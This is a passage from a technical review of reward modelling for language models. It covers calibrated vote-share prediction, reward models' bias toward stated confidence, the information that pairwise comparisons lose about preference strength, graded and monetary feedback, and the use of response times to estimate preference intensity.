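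A matching set could include functions with extreme outputs. Another theorem shows that developers can remove the functions whose outputs differ most from the raters' judgments with only a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is loose. In one case, it allows the typical error to grow from 5 points to 30.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues train one reward function on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, and then readjust the weights. They need the vote shares because majority labels, which most preference datasets use, exaggerate agreement. If 70% of raters prefer A, most of a random group of three will prefer it 78% of the time, and most of a random group of five will prefer it 84% of the time.

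The experiments tested sets of up to eight functions on four datasets, three with human raters and one with ten reward models as raters. On all four, two to four functions together had a lower squared error than the best possible single function limited to predicting 0% or 100% for each answer. Such a function has an error of 0.09 on a 70–30 split, whereas an ordinary reward model can predict 70% and have no error. The comparison therefore shows that several functions do better than one when only each function's order of preference matters. It does not show that they predict vote shares better than one well-calibrated reward model.

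Many different sets of functions can match the same vote shares, so the functions need not correspond to real groups of people. The method also assumes that each rater has fixed preferences. If every rater chose the same answer 70% of the time, it would represent them as two groups with opposite preferences. Matching the vote share for every pair also doesn't determine how many people like each answer best. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) gives an example with three answers and raters who hold all six possible rankings equally often. Every pair splits 50–50, and each answer is the favourite of a third of the raters. A model that assigns probability 1/3 to each of the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A, and 1/12 to each of the other four, also predicts 50–50 for every pair, but makes B the favourite of only a sixth of the raters.

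### Reward models favour stated confidence

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar tendency in reward models. They used RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9". They drew high confidence scores at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3.

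When two copies of the same better answer differed only in the line stating confidence, the reward model ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy higher in 2,884 cases and the low-confidence copy higher in 89. For copies of the worse answer, the counts were 2,598 and 374. ArmoRM scored the worse answer above the better one in 8% of pairs without confidence lines, and in 59% when the worse answer stated high confidence and the better one low confidence. The bias was much weaker in Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which scored the high-confidence copy higher about 60% of the time. The experiment does not establish the cause, but training data for reward models rarely includes explicit confidence scores, so the models may have generalised from raters' preference for a confident tone.

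Leng and colleagues tried two corrections, neither of which needs known correct answers. One, called PPO-M, trains the reward model further to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. In the reward model they corrected, the share of worse answers that scored higher with high confidence than with low confidence fell from 94% to 38%. Its accuracy on answers without a stated confidence barely changed.

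The other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the rewards during reinforcement learning. It scores each answer without its confidence line and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. If the answer is 2 points above average, a stated confidence of 9 out of 10 adds 1.6 points and a confidence of 1 subtracts 1.6. If the answer is 2 points below average, a confidence of 9 subtracts 1.6 points and a confidence of 1 adds 1.6. The table gives the calibration error of the confidence an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stated after reasoning through each question.

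| Questions | Before reinforcement | Ordinary reward model | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.437 | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.155 |
| Science | 0.094 | 0.127 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Common sense | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.156 | 0.117 |
| Popular misconceptions | 0.444 | 0.554 | 0.428 | 0.329 |
| Counting objects | 0.455 | 0.337 | 0.286 | 0.253 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.464 | 0.550 | 0.433 | 0.380 |

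All three versions were trained on some prompts that asked for a confidence score. Training with the ordinary reward model worsened calibration on four of the six sets but improved it on mathematics and counting, where the trained model also got many more answers right. Leng and colleagues conclude that standard reinforcement learning generally harms calibration, but training with the same reward model reduced calibration error on five of the six sets when the prompts did not ask for confidence.

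Both corrections reduced the error on every set, but the stated confidence still distinguished poorly between correct and incorrect answers. The chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than an incorrect one was between 52% and 66%, and guessing would give 50%. PPO-C also rewards exaggerated confidence, because its adjustment is proportional to how far the stated confidence is from the midpoint, so the largest reward always comes from stating 0 or 10.

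### Predicting the crowd or the truth

A calibrated prediction of raters' choices is useful when a developer wants to know about the choices themselves, such as which of two writing styles users will prefer, or which comparisons are so divided that they need more votes. Even then, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested topics than one that mirrors the population's views.

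The same prediction is misleading when raters share a mistake and the developer wants to know which answer is correct. Suppose raters compare a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,000 questions. On 800 questions, 90% choose the right answer. On the other 200, the wrong answer contains a persuasive error and 90% choose it. A reward model that gives the favoured answer 90% every time predicts the raters' choice rates exactly, but the favoured answer is correct on only 80% of the questions. Neither collecting more votes from similar raters nor giving more weight to raters who agree with the majority would reveal the problem.

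Checking a reward model's calibration requires questions with known answers. Thies and colleagues did this with RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark in which reward models must pick the best of four answers. They converted each model's scores into probabilities and compared these with how often the model was right. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that one small slip can ruin an answer to such tasks, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

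A developer could use the same kind of data to convert the predicted probability that raters will choose an answer into a probability that the answer is correct. In the example with 1,000 questions, this would turn every 90% into 80%. The new figure would be right on average, but the developer could not use it to tell which 200 questions had misled the raters.

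## Asking how much better: comparisons, grades and scores

Even a reward model that predicts every vote share exactly can lead a developer to choose the wrong answers, because its training data record which answer each rater preferred but not by how much. Preference strength matters whenever a developer has to weigh an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another, or one group of raters' wishes against another's.

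### What bare comparisons lose

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) illustrate the loss in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* with three methods of answering three prompts. The table adds numerical values to their example, with 1 for a perfect answer.

| Method | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
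| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

A beats C on two prompts out of three, although C's total is 2.7 and A's is 2. Suppose C's answers were worth only 0.1 each. Every comparison would come out the same, but C's total would fall to 0.3 and A would be the better choice. We therefore can't identify the better method in both cases from the comparisons alone.

Comparisons would be enough if the system could use A for the first two prompts and B for the third, for a total of 3. They are not enough when one method has to serve several prompts that the system cannot tell apart. C is the best single method, even though it doesn't give the best answer to any prompt. Zhao and colleagues call such a method a "compromise candidate", a term from voting theory.

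A majority of raters can also prefer the answer that is worse on average. Suppose 60 people find answer A better by 1 unit and 40 find answer B better by 4 units. A wins the vote, but B is better by an average of 1 unit, since (40 × 4 − 60 × 1)/100 = 1. This average assumes that a unit means the same to everyone, which we can't check from the votes.

Training a reward model on pooled comparisons tends to reproduce the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The comparisons won in the table are these points. Suppose the reward model cannot distinguish the prompts, so it gives each method one score. As with a single pair of answers, training settles on scores for which the Bradley–Terry model predicts as many wins for each method as that method actually had. If every pair comes up equally often, a higher score always means more predicted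 wins, so the scores follow the order of the wins. Here they are about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B. If some pairs come up more often than others, the scores can rank the methods differently from the Borda count.

### How much a model can lose

Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem affects every training method that uses only comparisons, whether or not it involves the Borda count. Their proof relies on a simplified account of training, in which a language model acquires all its abilities at the start and later training only changes when it uses them. They cite evidence for this account, such as the finding that reasoning behaviours exist in models before the training that makes them common.

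In the simplified picture, a language model has *m* strategies, each of which gives an answer to any prompt. The model converts a prompt into an internal representation and uses only that representation to pick a strategy, possibly at random. Further training can change how prompts map to representations and how representations map to strategies, but it adds no new strategies. The possible prompts far outnumber both the strategies and the representations, so the model cannot learn the best strategy for each prompt separately.

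The theorem makes generous assumptions about the data. The developer knows, without error, which of any two strategies gives the better answer to any prompt, and has unlimited computing power. Even so, for every training method there are some true values of the answers for which the best available model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows with √*m*. With 100 strategies, the argument runs as follows:

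1. Divide the prompts into ten groups at random. Because there are so many prompts, some division gives every representation a nearly equal mix of the groups, however training arranges the representations.
2. Let strategy 1 give the best answer to every prompt in group 1, strategy 2 to every prompt in group 2, and so on. The remaining strategies follow in the same fixed order on every prompt.
3. Give these comparisons to the training method and see which model it produces. For each representation, that model must use at least one of the ten leading strategies no more than a tenth of the time.
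4. Only now choose the true values. On prompts where the neglected strategy is best, make it worth almost 1 and every other strategy almost 0. On all other prompts, make every strategy worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the original order.

The values in step 4 agree with every comparison, so the training method could not have predicted them from the comparisons. Always using the neglected strategy would earn an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, almost six times the trained model's maximum of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the factor is about 50.

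This is a worst-case result, because the values in the proof are chosen after the training method's behavior is known. It rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how much developers lose in practice. Nobody knows how many strategies a real language model has in this sense.

Noise in raters' choices can remove the limit. If the 60 raters and the 40 raters in the earlier example all chose by a logistic rule with noise of 1, the 60 would pick A 73% of the time and the 40 would pick B 98% of the time. A's overall share would fall to 45%, so B, the answer with the higher average value, would win. Zhao and colleagues accept that with unlimited choices of this kind, one could infer the gaps in value and so learn the best model.

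But they show that a different noise rule restores the limit. Suppose raters choose an answer worth *u* over one worth *v* with probability *u*/(*u* + *v*). On one prompt, they prefer an answer worth 1 to one worth 0.1 in 91% of cases. On another, they prefer an answer worth 0.01 to one worth 0.001 equally often. The choices depend only on the ratio of the two values, so developers can't tell from them that the first prompt matters a hundred times more. Under this rule, the worst-case factor grows with *m*. It is larger than in the noiseless theorem because the proof allows some prompts to be far more valuable than others, whereas the earlier result held even when the values for each prompt added up to 1. Developers would have to know which rule their raters follow, and Zhao and colleagues consider such assumptions mostly impossible to verify.

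They suggest that backtracking, in which a language model stops to recheck its reasoning, is a compromise candidate. It lengthens easy answers without improving them, but corrects some difficult ones. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them as a rater would. It preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. This supports half of the argument, that backtracking loses comparisons when it isn't needed. Because both answers were always correct, the test could not measure how often backtracking would win by avoiding a mistake.

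A few numerical judgments may be enough to avoid the limit. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which the loss stays within a constant factor and the number of numerical questions grows only with the square of log *m*. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 would multiply the number of questions by four. They leave open how to word the questions so that the answers reflect true value.

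### Asking for an amount of money

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a simpler result and then collect the data that comparisons leave out. Two developers might agree about which answer is better on every prompt, but one cares most about medical accuracy and the other about style. Two language models are available, one better on a medical prompt and the other on a style prompt. Because the developers' comparisons are identical, any training method that uses only comparisons must give them both the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. Unlike the theorem about strategies, this argument needs no assumptions about how language models work inside, but it does not show how large the loss is.

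Such trade-offs do occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

One study measured preference strength by asking five raters to rank two answers and then say how much they would hypothetically pay, at most, to get the better answer instead of the worse one. In some questions, raters valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The raters made more than 25,000 judgments and said that giving amounts added roughly 6–10% to the time per item. Their agreement on a small shared set was about 67%.

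The reward model is trained to minimise (*d* − *w*)² instead of the usual loss, where *d* is the preferred answer's score minus the other's and *w* is the stated amount. An improvement worth $5 then counts as much as five improvements worth $1. Whitfill and Slocum first divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, so that a rater who names large sums doesn't dominate. This also removes any real difference in how much raters care. If the 40 people who preferred B by 4 units always gave amounts four times as large as everyone else's, the adjustment would make the two groups' amounts equal and A would win again. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this issue in their theory by treating the judgments as one developer's preferences.

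They compared ordinary DPO with a version that trains on the amounts:

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the model that the rater prefers overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Ranks new pairs of answers correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
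| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The evidence is clearest for the top row. It comes from a small experiment in which two models differed on only three prompts, so that raters could say which whole model they preferred. The two training methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases. Training on amounts favoured an acceptable model in 44 of these, and training on choices did so in 16. Both methods counted as right if the rater was indifferent.

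The remaining rows come from full training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on amounts improved the ranking of pairs that raters cared about and worsened it for differences in style, as the theory predicts. But both versions were close to chance on new pairs, and the results depended heavily on how far training allowed the model to move from its starting point. With a looser limit, training on amounts ranked 65% of new pairs correctly and training on choices 50%. With a tighter limit, both ranked only 34% correctly.

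A further experiment replaced the human amounts with exact gaps from another reward model, and training on these gaps gave a 50% higher average reward. This is probably close to the largest gain possible from using amounts, because the gaps contained no human error.

### Grades such as "slightly better"

Many rating forms already ask for a rough grade, but some developers discard most of that information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta collected four grades for its Llama 3 models, then merged the top two and threw away the pairs with weaker grades.

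*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the main formulas. Here σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and *d* is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The last column is for a case where seven of ten raters call A "significantly better" and three call B "slightly better".

| Method | Loss for one comparison | Values for "significantly", "better" and "slightly" | Fitted σ(*d*) for A over B |
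|---|---|---|---|
| No grades | −ln σ(*d*) | none | 70% |
| Fixed margin (Llama 2) | −ln σ(*d* − *k*) | *k* = 3, 2, 1 | 96% |
| Weighted loss (HelpSteer2) | −*k* ln σ(*d*) | *k* = 3, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Assigned probability | −*q* ln σ(*d*) − (1 − *q*) ln σ(−*d*) | *q* = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 | 74% |

A fixed margin requires a larger score gap for a stronger grade. A weighted loss, proposed in work on the public dataset HelpSteer2, counts one "significantly better" as three votes for "slightly better". Both make the scores reflect preference strength, but σ(*d*) no longer estimates the share of raters who choose A. A developer who read the 96% in the table as a vote share would be 26 points off. All three methods also depend on numbers chosen by hand. If "significantly better" counted as ten votes instead of three, the weighted loss would give 96% instead of 88%.

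Liu and colleagues propose giving the assigned probabilities a meaning that raters can use, by telling them that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. The grade then expresses a belief about other people, and researchers can check its calibration by asking more people. The method assumes that raters' grades average out to the true vote share, which requires some randomness. If 60% of people prefer A and the available grades are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, raters must say 50% in some cases and 75% in others. If every rater believes 60% and rounds to the nearest grade, they all say 50%. Hard labels have the same problem, but rounding to yes or no can shift a belief by up to 50 points, whereas rounding to these five grades can shift it by at most 12.5.

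Liu and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters whose grades satisfied the assumption exactly. On a benchmark unlike the training data, a small Llama reward model was 76.7% accurate when trained on plain choices, 80.2% with three grades and 81.0% with five. Training on the exact probabilities gave 81.9%, so most of the benefit came from adding a middle option. The pattern was similar for a small Gemma model. On new pairs of the same kind as the training data, the gains were under one percentage point.

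### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Afsharrad and colleagues learn the meaning of the grades from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. They assume that a rater perceives the score gap *d* with logistic noise and reports the grade whose band contains the perceived gap. HelpSteer2 has seven grades, from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to 3 (significantly better), so six cut-points separate the bands. The chance that the perceived gap falls below a cut-point *c* is σ(*c* − *d*), and the chance of each grade is the difference between this probability at the upper and lower ends of its band.

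Suppose the cut-points are at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A scores 2 points more than B. The model then predicts that raters will call A significantly better 27% of the time, better 35% and slightly better 20%, with a tie or a preference for B in the remaining 18%. Training adjusts the scores and the cut-points together to make the grades that raters gave as likely as possible.

The method needs a penalty on large cut-points. Without it, once every training example lies in the right band, doubling all the scores and cut-points always lowers the loss, so they grow without limit. The best version also keeps the cut-points symmetrical, so that "slightly better" and "slightly worse" cover bands of equal width. All raters share one set of cut-points, so the method can't correct for a rater who says "significantly" more readily than another.

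The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench, the benchmark of better and worse answers, for three language models trained on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3.

| Data and model | Fixed margin | Weighted loss | Assigned probability | Learned cut-points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
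| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

Learned cut-points have the best average, 78.5% compared with 76.8% for the weighted loss, but they come first in only three of the six rows. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, they beat the older methods in four of six cases. Each case had only one training run, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence.

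The reward model's accuracy in predicting the grades themselves is more relevant to preference strength. On held-out HelpSteer3 data, about 55% of predictions were exactly right and about 85% were within one level. A prediction that is one level off can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse the preference. On the 448 test comparisons in HelpSteer2, 29.7% of predictions were exactly right and 72.5% were within one level. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted cut-points to the scores of reward models they had already trained by the older methods. The best of these got 16.1% exactly right and 48.7% within one level, so learning the scores and cut-points together made the predictions much more accurate.

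Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the method makes milder mistakes. When it scored the worse answer higher, the two scores differed by 0.50 points on average, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data. Some of that difference probably comes from the penalty on large cut-points, which keeps all the scores small. A fairer test would compare how often each model is wrong when it predicts, say, a 90% chance that one answer is better.

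### When comparing is more accurate than scoring

Amounts and grades are useful only if people can give them accurately. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task had 100 participants, randomly assigned to one of two versions. In one, they gave a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. In the other, they judged which item in each pair had the larger number.

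To score both versions the same way, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons. Guessing that one person was 30 and the next was 40 counted as choosing the second. A tie counted as half an error. Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating images for a search query, have no correct answers, so their error rates measure how often people disagreed.

| Task | Errors, direct comparison | Errors, from scores | Median time, comparison | Median time, scores |
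|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

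Direct comparison had the lower error rate in every task, although the difference for taglines was small. For distances between cities, the order of people's numerical guesses was barely better than chance, yet people who compared the distances directly were right 83% of the time. Comparing was also faster, partly because people made one choice per pair instead of typing a number for every item.

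These results are consistent with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about the quantity of interest. If people compared two items by scoring each one and reporting which score was higher, their comparisons couldn't contain any information that the scores lacked. But people give comparisons and scores as separate answers, and the direct comparisons aren't derived from the scores. Someone looking at two circles side by side can see which is larger without estimating either area.

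The extra errors must come from something that varies between a person's answers, such as a shifting sense of the scale or a new mistake in each estimate. A general tendency to guess too high or too low cannot explain them, because the researchers compared consecutive answers from the same person, and a constant bias would affect both numbers and leave their order unchanged.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) later introduced a significance test for this question. For each pair of items, the test compares how often one beats the other in direct comparisons and in comparisons derived from ratings. It makes almost no assumptions about how people choose. On real data it found a statistically significant difference, which is strong evidence that people don't simply compare hidden ratings. The test shows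 only that the two kinds of data differ, so the evidence that direct comparisons are more accurate still comes from the error rates.

A score can contain several bits of information and a comparison at most one, so comparisons can have fewer errors per answer and still give worse estimates. Shah and colleagues therefore estimated the true numbers from the answers of five randomly chosen people per version, and repeated this 100 times for three of the tasks. For the comparisons they used the Thurstone model, which resembles Bradley–Terry but assumes the noise follows a bell curve.

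| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Comparisons gave a better order in all three tasks (a higher rank correlation) and a clearly lower squared error for distances. Scores had a very slightly lower squared error for spelling, but the results varied so much between repetitions that this difference means little. Before measuring squared error, the researchers rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, as they did with the true values. Comparisons cannot provide that scale, so the test gave them information that a developer comparing two prompts would lack.

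Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the best possible error shrinks at the same rate for both kinds of answer as the number of answers grows, apart from a constant factor. The better method therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, and collecting more data won't change which one it is. The proof assumes that the noise level is known and the true values lie within known limits. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

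These experiments did not include grades or amounts of money. To give either one, raters judge the difference between two answers they see side by side, so both methods may keep much of the accuracy of direct comparison. A project could check this by asking half its raters for a plain choice and the other half for a choice with a grade, then comparing how often each half picks the right answer on items with known answers. If grading made raters less accurate, the project could ask for grades on only a sample of pairs, or try to infer preference strength from how long raters take to decide.

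## Response time as a measure of preference strength

A labelling site can record how long raters take over each comparison without asking them to do anything more. If people decide faster when they clearly prefer one answer, these times contain information about preference strength that the choices leave out. Most attempts to extract it rely on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists and neuroscientists use to explain both what people choose and how long they take.

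### How the model links choice and time

In the model, a rater comparing A and B accumulates evidence in a running total that starts at zero. The total moves partly at random and partly at a steady rate *v*, called the drift, which is positive if the rater prefers A. The rater chooses A when the total reaches +*b* and B when it reaches −*b*. The boundary *b* represents caution, because a rater with a higher boundary waits for more evidence. If the random part has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

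- the chance of choosing A is σ(2*bv*), where σ is the logistic function
- the mean decision time is (*b*/*v*) tanh(*bv*), or *b*² if *v* is zero.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2*bv*, so the drift-diffusion model adds response times to a model that developers already use. The table gives results for *b* = 1, where a rater with no preference takes 1 unit of time on average. The last column is the number of untimed choices needed to estimate *v* as precisely as one timed choice. Its values follow from variance formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025), which assume that raters share the same preferences and that the boundary is known.

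| Drift *v* | Chance of choosing A | Mean time | Standard deviation of times | Untimed choices per timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.12 | about 190 |

Response times are most useful when the choice is nearly certain. At drifts of 2 and 4 almost everyone chooses A, so a developer would need a couple of hundred choices to tell the two drifts apart. The mean time at a drift of 4 is half that at 2, and about twenty timed answers are enough to show the difference. A single time is weak evidence, though, because times vary so much at any given drift. In this model the time also doesn't depend on which option the rater chooses, so it indicates the size of the preference, and the choice is still needed for the direction.

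### The average preference of a mixed crowd

If all raters have the same drift, we can recover it by coding each choice as +1 for A or −1 for B, dividing the mean choice by the mean time, and multiplying by *b*. This fails when raters' drifts differ. In the earlier crowd, 60 people prefer A by 1 unit and 40 prefer B by 4. If everyone has a boundary of 1, A receives about 53% of the votes, although the average preference is 1 unit in favour of B. A crowd in which everyone prefers A by 0.06 units would produce the same vote, so we can't recover the average from choices alone.

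Response times do distinguish these crowds. In the uniform crowd, people take about 1 unit of time whichever answer they choose. In the mixed crowd, those who choose A take 0.76 on average and those who choose B take 0.33. But dividing the mean choice by the mean time still gives 0.10 in favour of A, which is the wrong sign.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this problem by weighting each answer according to its time. For a boundary of 1, their formula gives these weights:

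| Decision time | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

They prove that these are the only smoothly varying weights for which the average of weight times choice equals the drift, whatever the drift is. Because the result holds for each person separately, it also holds for the average of a mixed crowd, even if every rater is anonymous and answers only once. In the example, the 60 mild raters contribute +1 each on average and the other 40 contribute −4 each, which gives the correct average of −1. When raters see different pairs of answers, a developer can use ordinary linear regression to predict the weighted choices from measured features of the answers.

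The weights depend on the boundary, which nobody observes. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers. To produce a very fast answer, the running total has to cover the whole distance *b* in almost no time, and the drift hardly helps over such a short period. The rarity of very fast answers therefore depends almost entirely on the boundary. To measure it, they average e^(−*λT*) over all the recorded times *T*. If *λ* is large, only the fastest answers affect this average, which we can call *L*(*λ*), and −ln *L*(*λ*)/√(2*λ*) approaches *b* as *λ* grows. The approach is slow, so they combine two values of *λ*:

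estimated *b* = [ln *L*(*λ*) − ln *L*(4*λ*)] / √(2*λ*).

In one of the simulations, the true boundary was 1.25. At the *λ* used for a million answers, the single-value version would settle at about 1.17, while the combined version has almost no bias. Both remain sensitive to chance because so few answers are fast enough to affect them.

Most of the tests used simulated response times. In the simplest, raters with drifts averaging 0.25 compared one pair of answers. The new method's error kept falling as the number of judgments grew from a thousand to a million. A Bradley–Terry estimate from choices alone stopped improving, even though the researchers gave it the true boundary. When the drifts were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, for example, it would settle at 0.22 instead of 0.25, however many judgments were collected. The results were similar when simulated raters compared many different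 pairs described by four features. The drift-diffusion model generated all these times, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show that people behave this way.

In one test, Echenique and colleagues used response times from an existing dataset in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum today ($0.50 to $9.50) and $10 after a delay of between a day and a year. They used each person's choices alone to estimate how much that person cared about money and about delay, then averaged the estimates. They then tried to recover this average from random samples of the choices, without identifying who made each one. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity to the average (1 is a perfect match) was about 0.998 with response times and between 0.993 and 0.994 without them, corresponding to errors of roughly 4 and 6.5 degrees in the direction of the estimate.

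That is a real improvement, though choices alone already solved the problem quite well. The test covers only the balance between money and delay, not the overall strength of people's preferences, because the target has no fixed scale. People can also read two sums of money much faster than two AI answers.

Averaging drifts across people also assumes that the randomness in the evidence is the same for everyone, because the model measures each person's drift against that randomness. Echenique and colleagues hope that measuring intensity will avoid Arrow's theorem, under which no voting rule based only on rankings can satisfy a few basic conditions of fairness and efficiency. But if two people care equally and one processes the evidence more clearly, that person will decide faster at the same accuracy, and the method may count them as caring more.

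### A loss that tolerates errors in the mean time

Sawarni and colleagues use times to train a reward model when all raters share the same preferences. For a boundary of 1, the true score gap *r* between two answers equals the mean choice divided by the mean time. The obvious approach is to estimate the mean time *t* for each pair and minimise

(*Y* − *r t*)²,

where *Y* is the rater's choice, coded as +1 or −1. Any error in *t* passes straight into the scores. If the true gap is 2, the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482. Overestimating the time by 10% reduces the estimated gap to 1.82.

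Their alternative uses each recorded time *T* and a rough first estimate *r*₀, which can come from an ordinary reward model trained on choices:

(*Y* − (*T* − *t*) *r*₀ − *r t*)².

The extra term corrects for the error in *t*. If *t* is still 10% too high and *r*₀ is 1.8 instead of 2, the new estimate is 1.98. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the two original errors, so it is small when both are small. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal. For reward models that are linear in the answers' features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with preference strength when training uses choices alone, but only linearly with this loss.

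All the experiments used simulated response times. In one, random neural networks supplied the true scores for 2,000 pairs. Compared with training on choices, the new loss reduced the squared error of the estimated scores by 29% at a boundary of 0.5 and by half at 2.5. The value lost by picking the wrong option fell by only 15% and 18%, and the simpler loss did almost as well on that measure. In this experiment, response times improved estimates of the size of preferences more than estimates of their direction.

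Another experiment used the public collection Pick-a-Pic, which contains about 500,000 images that programs generated from written prompts. The new loss again had the lowest error. An existing reward model supplied the "true" scores, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the times. The experiment therefore shows that the loss works with complicated inputs, but it does not test whether people's response times reveal how much they like an image.

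### Relative speed among similar items

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that when the same person judges similar items, a faster choice tends to reflect a stronger preference, without assuming any formula for response times. It groups comparisons by rater, and sometimes by text length, and sorts each group from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to score the chosen answer higher in every comparison, with larger score gaps for the faster choices in each group.

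Suppose a group contains two comparisons, and the model scores the chosen answer higher by *s*₁ in the faster one and by *s*₂ in the slower one. Training maximises

e^(*s*₁)/(e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + 1) × e^(*s*₂)/(e^(*s*₂) + 1).

The formula gives 0.49 when the faster choice has a gap of 2 and the slower one has a gap of 1, and swapping the gaps gives 0.22. The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. Ranking it last pushes the other gaps above zero. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. In larger groups, the order of the times also affects the scores, so the scores no longer estimate how often raters choose each answer.

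The grouping was essential with simulated times. Kaufmann and colleagues generated choices and times from the drift-diffusion model, then multiplied the times by a different random factor for each of five groups to imitate fast and slow raters. In the table, strength correlation is the correlation between the sizes of the predicted and true score gaps.

| Training method | Correct choices | Strength correlation |
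|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 76.3% | 0.50 |
| Relative speed within groups | 77.7% | 0.56 |
| Relative speed across all groups | 69.9% | 0.33 |
| Shuffled times within groups | 67.2% | 0.23 |

The method raised accuracy more, from 76.9% to 80.8%, when a less noisy formula generated the response times. Comparing response times across raters worked worse than ignoring them.

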